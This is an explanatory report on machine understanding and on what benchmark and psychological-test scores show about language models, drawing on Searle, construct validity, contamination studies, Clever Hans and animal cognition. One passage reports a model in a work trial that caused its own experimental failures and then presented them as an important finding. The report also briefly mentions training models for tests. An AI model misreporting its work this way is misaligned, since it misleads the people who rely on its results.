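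Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus story depends on the assumption that a word's meaning is the thing it refers to. "Justice" doesn't refer to anything we can point at. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps we have seen, because we can imagine one made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or a scent used by intelligent ants. Each is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words and ideas, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Text carries traces of these relations because people who had the ideas wrote it. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", much as people once lacked part of the meaning of "water" because they didn't know its chemical composition.

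This account works better for "stamp" than for "red" or "coconut", and Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a more radical objection. It grants, for the sake of argument, that the meaning of "and" consists in the rules for reasoning with it, and that a model's outputs follow those rules. It still holds that the word means nothing when a model produces it, because it ties meaning to a speaker's intentions, which it argues a model lacks. The dispute is then about whether a model can mean anything at all, rather than what it has learned, and no success at using the word could settle that.

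Perhaps a speaker doesn't need personal contact with what a word refers to. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still talk about it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's suggestion that language models may inherit reference from the community that wrote their training text. If so, the octopus could have a word that refers to coconuts even though it still couldn't find a coconut.

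Researchers can measure how much of the world's structure text preserves. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues did this for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took 18 common colour words and tested whether words with similar internal representations in three early language models, trained only on text, also named similar-looking colours. They measured how similar two colours look to people by the distance between them in a standard colour space. When the representations came from words used in sentences, the best correlations for two of the models, BERT and ELECTRA, were between 0.23 and 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures rank the similarities in the same order. The relation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

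They also trained a simple formula to predict a colour's position in the colour space from a model's representation. In the best cases, it explained 76 to 78 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled colours, so the models' representations contained a rough map of colour without any visual input. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored between 70 and 72 on the same measure, so much of the information must lie in fairly obvious patterns of use. However, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro collected almost a million colour descriptions for *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) and found that representations matched the colour space considerably less well when the descriptions were subjective or abstract.

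These results make Harnad's dictionary problem look less hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have even matched words across two languages without being given any translations, by comparing how the words within each language relate to one another. Someone with only a Chinese dictionary could in principle work out much of how its words are related. Those relations would not show which word named the colour of blood, but a few examples from outside the dictionary might be enough to work out the rest.

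### Senses, pictures and tools

The gaps in what models learn from text should be largest where people rely most on their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two groups of 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings covered qualities such as how emotional a word is, while others covered how strongly people experience a thing through each sense or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings were most like people's on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, less like them on the senses, and least like them on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual ratings.

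Harnad's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that text lacks the information the models were missing. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes later work in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on sensory and movement words. That training used numbers typed by people and gave the model no body. The model may already have had the information without using it, or it may have learned to imitate human ratings.

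The differences extend beyond words about the senses and movement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models also anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people, although text might have seemed enough to learn those concepts.

Most leading models are now trained on images as well as text, so researchers can test whether the images help. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compared Llama models trained on text with closely matched versions also trained on images, and gave both only written questions. The versions trained on images rated the concreteness of words more like people do, and their advantage was larger for more concrete words. But *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that on a task about sensory contrasts, models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts, and sometimes worse. Most models scored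 between 50 and 70 per cent, and the highest score was 72.21 per cent, by BERT, a text-only model from 2018. Training on images therefore improves some judgements about words, but does not reliably improve a model's grasp of what things are like to the senses.

Vision can't be essential to understanding words either. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites evidence that children blind from birth use "look", "see" and the names of colours appropriately from an early age. These children can touch, hear and deal with other people, so they are not in the octopus's position, but they show that someone can learn a good deal about colour from how others talk about it.

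Many current models also act. They run programs, search the web and operate other software, then adjust what they do next based on the results. If a model writes that a program will print a certain number and it prints another, something outside the text it learned from has contradicted it. For Searle this would change nothing, because a picture reaches the model as a set of numbers and the result of an action arrives as more symbols, as in the robot with a man inside. For Harnad it should matter somewhat, because such a system has some of the links to the world that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. It can say which object in a photograph is the coconut, for example, and so falls somewhere between T2 and T3.

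### What would "understanding" have to mean?

In a 2022 survey of researchers who use computers to study language, conducted before ChatGPT appeared, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the figure from a 2023 review by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who described the field as split and called for a broader science of intelligence that would study distinct kinds of understanding.

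Later writers disagree about Searle's argument. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, applies it to models that correct their own mistakes. A student who learns from an error fits it into a wider grasp of the subject, whereas a model, in her view, only adjusts to statistical patterns. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, by contrast, declares the Chinese Room "fatally undermined" by language models. Better models can't refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect. But if studies of their internal workings find structure like that of colour space, they could weaken the intuition that the models can only be shuffling symbols. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and co-author of the colour study, takes this view and argues that we should examine the representations instead of relying on thought experiments.

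Asking models whether they understand is no help. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asked ChatGPT in 2024, it answered that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle, it answered that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have written both things many times, and a system trained on their writing can repeat either. Searle's report from inside the room is evidence because we already know that he can tell whether he understands a language.

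The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that nobody can settle such questions without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. Schank had given one in 1978, saying that his program understood a story if it could build a linked chain of causes representing what happened. By that definition, the program understood the burnt hamburger story. Searle thought this stretched the meaning of the word. He allowed that understanding comes in degrees, and said that his German was worse than his French, but he said the computer understood nothing, just like his car and his adding machine.

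This report has used "understanding" to mean an ability to explain, draw consequences and handle new cases. Understanding in this sense can be partial, and behaviour can provide good evidence of it. A model could understand contracts well but the feel of wet sand badly. The two sides would still have to agree on which new cases count and how many failures are too many.

Anyone who thinks understanding also requires contact with things must say how much and what kind of contact. If the condition excludes a model trained on photographs, it should not also exclude a blind person's knowledge of colour. Once people agreed on a condition, they could test for it by handing the machine a coconut or, as Harnad suggests, by enclosing a blue object with a letter and asking about it.

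Searle later tied understanding to consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support this. If understanding requires consciousness, a harder test of behaviour would not show that a machine understands. Harnad, who also cares most about whether there is a conscious subject doing the understanding, accepts that no test in his hierarchy could establish this, not even the one that requires a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person.

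## What does a benchmark score measure?

People who build or buy AI systems compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and seldom ask whether a machine understands in Searle's sense. Every system gets the same tasks and nobody has to decide whether it seems human, so a benchmark avoids some faults of the Turing test. But it is still a behavioural test, and its score is only a percentage of right answers. People who report the score often say that the system can "reason" or "understand". In Konigsberg's example, a language model passed the US medical licensing examination, and people reported this as evidence of medical reasoning without studying how the model had reached its answers.

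### From right answers to an ability

Psychologists faced the same problem with IQ tests. In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this definition to serve only until research produced a better one. As a permanent definition, it would mean that no intelligence test could be wrong. If two tests ranked people differently, they would be measuring different things, both called intelligence.

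Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in 1955 how a psychological test could fail to measure what it is meant to measure. They treated intelligence or anxiety as a construct, a general quality that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct. A theory about the construct predicts what else should be true of people with high scores. For example, people should score higher on an anxiety test when they are awaiting surgery than when they are on holiday. If enough of these predictions fail, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

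*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks. Several of them are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. If they do, models that score well on one should also score well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. The simplest mathematical version assumes that a model's score on each benchmark has two parts:

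score = (loading × ability) + everything else

The loading measures how strongly that benchmark depends on the ability, and "everything else" includes luck and the peculiarities of the questions. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72.

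Discriminant validity is the harder condition to meet. Larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a mathematics benchmark may correlate with a test of almost anything. The correlation then shows that the scores have a common cause, but not that the cause is mathematical reasoning. Still, a model that is better overall can be worse in a particular field. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates separate versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the main index but three points lower on software engineering.

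A single benchmark shows how much the step from score to ability takes for granted. GSM8K is a set of several thousand word problems at primary-school level, and a computer marks each final answer right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of them right. Anyone who concludes that the model can reason is assuming that:

1. The model would do about as well on other problems of the same kind.
2. It worked through the problems and did not use a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the questions that gives right answers without the ability being tested.
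3. Its score depends mainly on reasoning, and not on reading, arithmetic or putting the answer in the required format.
4. The same reasoning would work in other subjects, such as law or planning a journey.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but they are more doubtful about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators wrote that its difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logic, so a model could score higher because it reads better.

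Konigsberg argues that better benchmarks can't solve the problem, for the reason Block's lookup machine illustrates. This argument holds for systems that would give the same answer to every possible question. But a model that has memorised answers will usually respond to new questions differently from one that works them out, so experimenters can check the first two assumptions by studying behaviour alone.

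### Chess

For decades many researchers expected that a program that played excellent chess would have to be intelligent in other ways too. Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that because people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, a program that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

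In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, had given it a formula for scoring positions, and it searched for the move that led to the best position it could force. It could not explain its moves in conversation, play draughts or talk about poetry.

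Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could beat the best human chess player, but it did not justify any conclusion about other abilities. In people, strong chess goes with years of study and an ability to learn and plan that is useful elsewhere. A chess title is therefore some evidence of that ability in a person, but not in Deep Blue, which reached the same standard without it.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

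The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a new test of understanding in 2011, partly because contests based on the Turing test had rewarded programs that were clearly not intelligent. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, whose doctoral thesis contained the original example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. The best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large. The right answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", it becomes the suitcase.

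Readers answer easily because they know that a thing must be smaller than its container. The pairing was meant to defeat tricks. The two sentences differ by only one or two words, so a program that ignores those words will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. A program that always chose the nearest noun would be right half the time, no better than chance. The rules also excluded pairs that word associations could solve. They disallow "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

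At a Winograd schema contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Kocijan's team reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019. That November, another team reached 90.1 per cent with RoBERTa, an early language model that could not hold a conversation or follow instructions. The team had trained it further on a large collection of similar problems.

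Two of Kocijan's co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge. They now accept that solving these problems is no substitute for testing common sense, "let alone for intelligence". They also found the rules much harder to apply than they had expected, because whether word association is enough to solve an item depends on which texts one searches and how subtle an association one counts. The designers were thinking of simple counts of which words occur together, but a network trained on a vast quantity of text can use far more complicated patterns.

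Those patterns may include some common sense. Abdou and colleagues found that text preserves a rough map of colour, and it could also preserve facts about trophies and suitcases. So RoBERTa may have known something about physical objects, but its score doesn't show how much. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) tested later language models on working out which words refer to the same thing. They did well on standard benchmarks but often failed after slight changes to the context that a person would be expected to handle. Those models included Llama 3.1, released in 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

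### Do critics move the goalposts?

AI researchers often complain that critics change the standard for intelligence each time a machine meets it, which is the "AI effect" that Gonçalves describes. The complaint is fair against anyone who treated chess as proof of intelligence until 1997 and changed their mind only because a machine had won, since no result could persuade such a person.

Several critics of the Winograd challenge objected to it before any program succeeded. Hofstadter, whose guess about chess had turned out wrong, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem and leave understanding unsolved. The computer scientist Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. In 2012 Craig Boutilier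 asked the organisers whether success at their challenge alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

Anyone who proposes a test ought to answer Boutilier's question in advance. If a system then passes without the abilities that were supposed to come with success, it is reasonable to reject the test. Cronbach and Meehl would call this a failed prediction. People had predicted that a champion chess program would be able to do much else, but Deep Blue could not, so they were wrong about what chess measures. A critic can't use the same defence to reject one test after another when a single system has passed them all, because that system plainly can do much else.

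### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A high score can also mislead because the model has seen the test. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions and can work out half of the other 70. It gets 30 plus 35 right, a score of 65 per cent. A second model that has memorised none of the answers but can work out 65 per cent of such questions would get the same score. On 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, the first model would get about 50 right and the second about 65.

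If *m* is the share of questions memorised and *s* is the share of the others that the model can solve, then:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

Many combinations of *m* and *s* would fit the score on the original test alone. Testing the model on new questions gives *s*, and the equation then gives *m*. In the example, (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, the 30 per cent the model had memorised.

New questions don't reliably expose shortcuts, because questions written in the same way may contain the same patterns that make the shortcuts work. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American school mathematics contest that students take without calculators. The question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how a model would do with larger numbers. Questions from another year's contest wouldn't reveal this kind of weakness, but changing the numbers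 in the old questions could.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares leading models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of questions written to match it in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to show larger drops, which points to contamination as one cause. By the formula above, a drop from 65 to 57 per cent would mean that a model had memorised about 19 per cent of the questions. The most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst affected could solve many problems they had not seen.

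Epoch AI made a similar check on current models with video games (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Slay the Spire is a strategy card game that came out nearly ten years ago, so the training data contain a great deal of advice about it. Its sequel appeared in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its games of the original and 35 per cent of its games of the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so these results need to be compared with those of the best human players, who win an estimated 85 per cent of games at the original's hardest setting and about 95 per cent at the sequel's. Relative to them, GPT-6 Astra still did better at the sequel, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had relied mainly on memorised advice. Some of that advice may still apply to the sequel, however.

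Contamination can be more gradual than memorising answers. When many developers try to raise their scores on the same popular benchmark, they keep the methods that work, and these may suit its questions better than other questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. They recommend that designers keep some questions secret and test regularly for contamination.

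### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also looked at how researchers design benchmarks in general. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and used a language model to help with the first round of screening. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

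| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |

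Even when benchmark designers defined what they were testing, 47.8 per cent of the definitions were of something people disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Scoring by exact match is quick and consistent, but it gives a right answer the same credit whether the model reasoned, remembered or guessed.

The lack of statistics matters because many published comparisons depend on small differences. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56 to 74 per cent. Another model that gets 70 right on a different 100 questions of the same kind may be no better.

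The review shows how often designers fail to justify their claims, but a benchmark can measure the right thing even if nobody has checked. The judgements also involved some discretion. Second reviewers went over 46 of the papers, and their agreement with the first averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to one of these conferences. The problem has not gone away since 2024. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported on eight new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI. Reviewers verified one benchmark, found three flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

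### Does a score predict anything beyond the test?

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

Memorised solutions can't account for all of this improvement. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The score is therefore good evidence that the model can solve very hard problems that other people have set and that have a definite answer. Tier 4 does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. It also can't show which future models are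 better, because the score is already close to the maximum.

Epoch AI tested some of those other abilities by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. Six models each attempted eleven tasks, such as designing graphics, analysing data centres and planning research. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The researchers marked the results by the standards they apply to human work, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65 per cent.

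A score of 65 per cent did not mean that the models could do 65 per cent of the job. Hong and colleagues would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, and the models may have earned most of their marks on the easier requirements. In one task GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then mistook these failures for a lack of ability in the other models and reported them as an important finding.

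*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Although GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, their results at work differed: GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

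GPT-6.2 Astra's average matched GPT-6 Astra's in October, although its index score was several points higher. Fable 5.2 had improved on both measures. If the two rounds are comparable, a higher index score went with better work for Fable but not for Astra.

The study has eleven tasks, so changing one result from complete failure to complete success raises the average by nine points, and a gap of 17 points could come from a few tasks. Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, models will always fall short on the tasks that remain. Such a study is useful for finding what models still can't do, but it understates how much of the work they can already take over.

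Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks were mostly research and design, so both rankings could be accurate for the work they cover. A law firm or a hospital would need some evidence that its own work is similar before using either ranking to choose a model.

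Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' usefulness at work. Designers often choose questions to separate new models from older ones rather than to compare models with people. Designers also favour tasks that a computer can mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The first two reasons would apply even if no model had ever seen a test question. Judging whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running takes an expert's time, so benchmarks contain few such tasks, and the models did worst on tasks of this kind.

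Scores remain useful for purposes that need fewer assumptions. A fair test with enough questions can rank models on the kind of task it contains. It can also refute a claim that no model can do something, as FrontierMath has done for the claim that language models could not solve such problems. Repeating the same test shows progress over time. Mantell and Stewart report that, on a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity, the best model that anyone can download scores about as well as the best private models did six or seven months earlier. This comparison is informative whether or not the models understand what they are doing, if the tests are equally fair to all of them.

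## When a model passes a psychological test, does it have the ability tested?

Psychologists often study babies and animals, which can't explain their own thinking, and have learned to be wary of right answers. A subject may pass a test for a reason its designer never considered, and the best-known example is the horse Clever Hans. Psychologists' main safeguard is the control experiment, a changed version of the test on which two explanations of the same success predict different results. Researchers have recently given language models many of the psychological tests designed for people, and they disagree about what the scores mean.

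### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic for visitors to a courtyard in Berlin. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with counting balls, bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine tenths. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and know the calendar. Fraud seemed unlikely because he answered strangers when von Osten was away, and several well-known zoologists said they were convinced.

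That September thirteen people, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, investigated the horse. They reported that they had found no tricks and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and they recommended a serious study. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though Stumpf protested that the group had taken no position on that. Accounts still often say the inquiry found Hans's abilities genuine, including Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025).

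Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst carried out most of the serious study that autumn. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst explains that he began by making sure nobody present knew the answer. If Hans could calculate, the questioner's ignorance should make no difference. Pfungst held up number cards that only the horse could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98 per cent of 42 tests. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when they repeated the problems with the numbers known. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or a bad mood.

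Hans evidently needed someone who knew the answer, but it wasn't clear how the answer reached him. Von Osten thought the horse's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question spoken only inwardly. Pfungst therefore fitted large blinders so that Hans could hear but not see the questioner beside him. In the 35 tests in which the questioner was certainly out of sight, Hans gave two right answers. In another 56 tests he wore the same blinders but could see the questioner, and he was right 89 per cent of the time, so the discomfort of the blinders could not explain his failures.

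A poorly made control can seem to confirm the wrong explanation. Von Osten had at first offered smaller blinders, and Hans, who tried hard to see the questioner, could sometimes look round them. One supporter who used them found that Hans still got half the answers right, and a newspaper reported that the horse could answer without seeing anyone.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and when the taps reached the right number he raised his head a little. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Other questioners, including Pfungst, made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst then learned to make them on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

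Von Osten explained the first set of failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Like PARRY's paranoia, this could excuse almost any mistake. But it didn't explain why Hans also failed when he wore blinders and the questioner knew the answer. Von Osten was furious with the horse, believed in him again the next day, and later forbade further experiments.

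Hans did have a remarkable ability to respond to movements so small that a professional circus manager had missed them. His answers did need explaining, but people were wrong about what he was doing, although they could have seen that he never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting. A language model can't see an examiner's face, but a written question may also contain unintended clues, such as its resemblance to a famous puzzle.

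### Do infants prefer those who help?

Pfungst settled his question within a few months. A more typical dispute began in 2007, when Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies of six and ten months preferred helpful characters. The babies watched a wooden disc with large plastic eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape pushed the climber to the top, and in another a third shape pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the babies these two shapes, most reached for the helper. The babies might simply have liked upward movement, so the researchers repeated the scenes with an eyeless block that never moved by itself, and the preference disappeared.

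In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) noticed another difference between the scenes. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, but never after being pushed down. They showed versions with the bouncing in different places to three new groups of ten-month-olds.

| When the climber bounced | If babies like helpers, they choose | If babies like bouncing, they choose | Babies who chose the helper |
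|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after help | The helper | The helper | 12 of 16 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | The helper | The hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Both | The helper | Either | 8 of 16 |

The experiment in the first row repeats the original and can't distinguish between the explanations, however many babies take part. Both experiments in the other rows test the explanations against each other, and their results supported the one based on bouncing.

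Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that Scarf's group had unintentionally changed something else. In the original scenes, the climber's eyes were fixed so that it looked uphill, towards its goal. In the new ones, the pupils were loose and rolled downwards, so babies might not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top. Hamlin showed each group's videos to 24 babies. The climber bounced at the top in both, yet 20 babies chose the helper after the original videos and only 9 after Scarf's, so bouncing alone was evidently not enough to produce the preference.

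Both explanations are now in doubt because two later studies did not find the preference for the helper that they were meant to explain. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 babies chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2024) then organised a replication in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 babies and could use the results of 567. In the social version, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. Babies may have no reliable preference in this task, or the preference may be weak or develop later.

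Mitchell ends her account of the dispute there, but it has continued. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, July 2026) reports an experiment with a different story, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. The researchers tested babies over video calls and measured where they looked rather than what they reached for. The babies looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. In further experiments, some puppets acted out of character one time in five. The results were mixed when the odd act came last, and the babies showed no reliable preference when it came first. Woo and colleagues also cite combined analyses of many studies that still find an overall preference for helpers.

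After nineteen years the original question remains open, but researchers know much more about what could produce a positive result. Mitchell holds up the dispute as an example because each group looked for a rival explanation and designed an experiment to test it, which she thinks AI researchers do too rarely. A language model may be withdrawn long before such a dispute is over, but models are far easier to test than babies. In her first experiment, Hamlin got usable results from 48 babies and had to exclude another 30, mostly because they were fussy, did not choose or had parents who interfered. An experimenter can put hundreds of altered questions to a model in an afternoon, so AI researchers have less excuse for not testing rival explanations.

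### Lessons from babies and animals

The psychologist Michael Frank made the comparison with language models in a 2023 essay, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*. He asked readers to imagine meeting aliens and wanting to know whether they share our concepts or understand other minds. He argued that developmental psychologists have methods for such questions because they have long asked them about children. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) offers five principles based on research with animals. Mitchell's six principles draw on research with both children and animals, and overlap heavily with these five.

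Mitchell's first principle is to be suspicious of one's own reactions. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified, and people misread machines in the same way when they attribute understanding to them, which is called the ELIZA effect. Tests designed for people can lead to similar mistakes. A child who passes a test of reasoning about other minds has almost certainly never read research on it, so the test's designers didn't need to rule that out, but a language model may have read thousands of articles about the test.

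According to both lists, researchers should look for other ways to pass a test. Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to choose the matching one. The chimpanzees were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which choice to make in which situation, rather than the general idea of matching.

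Another principle is to vary the materials. When researchers tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture, they had to consider that more shapes usually cover more of the picture, so the monkeys could judge by area instead. If the researchers shrank the shapes to keep the total area equal, the monkeys could go by the size of each shape. The researchers used seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a different way of passing without any sense of number.

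The number of test items also matters. Pigeons that learned a matching task with 24 pictures memorised the answers, but with sets of up to 768 pictures they switched to a general rule. Memorising becomes less practical as the number of cases grows, as in Shieber's larger-scale argument about lookup tables. But a language model can memorise far more than a pigeon, so a few hundred questions of a familiar type may not be enough to rule out memorisation.

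Comparative psychologists traditionally prefer the explanation that requires the least sophisticated mental ability, a rule known as Morgan's Canon. Rane and colleagues recommend a similar rule for language models. The rule is a useful reminder to test simple explanations, but it is less clear which explanation is simple when a machine has an enormous memory. Recalling the answer to a famous riddle is simpler than solving it. But if a model solves a long series of new problems, recall could explain its success only if it had stored an answer close to each one, so reasoning may be the simpler explanation.

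Both lists also recommend studying wrong answers as well as right ones, and giving the subject a fair chance to show what it can do. Rane and colleagues add a useful way to describe clear behaviour whose cause is unclear. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups, and do so less as the pups grow up. Biologists call this "functional" teaching because it has the effects of teaching, whether or not the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, one could say that a model that passes the tests has a functional grasp of other people's beliefs, and leave open how it passes them.

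Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) reports that Mitchell still considers existing methods of measuring machine cognition inadequate. It also discusses recent breakthroughs in mathematics made with AI. These are compatible with Mitchell's view, since a proof can be correct whatever ability produced it.

### A test that animals take

Rane and colleagues applied their principles to transitive inference, the ability to work out that if A is bigger than B, and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Researchers have studied this ability in animals from rats to wasps, and any current chatbot can explain it. Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

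In the first experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o six statements that linked seven items in a chain, then asked it about every pair. Some chains listed animals from largest to smallest, and others reversed the order, which made the statements false. A third kind used meaningless strings of characters. All three kinds have the same logic and differ only in how much general knowledge can help.

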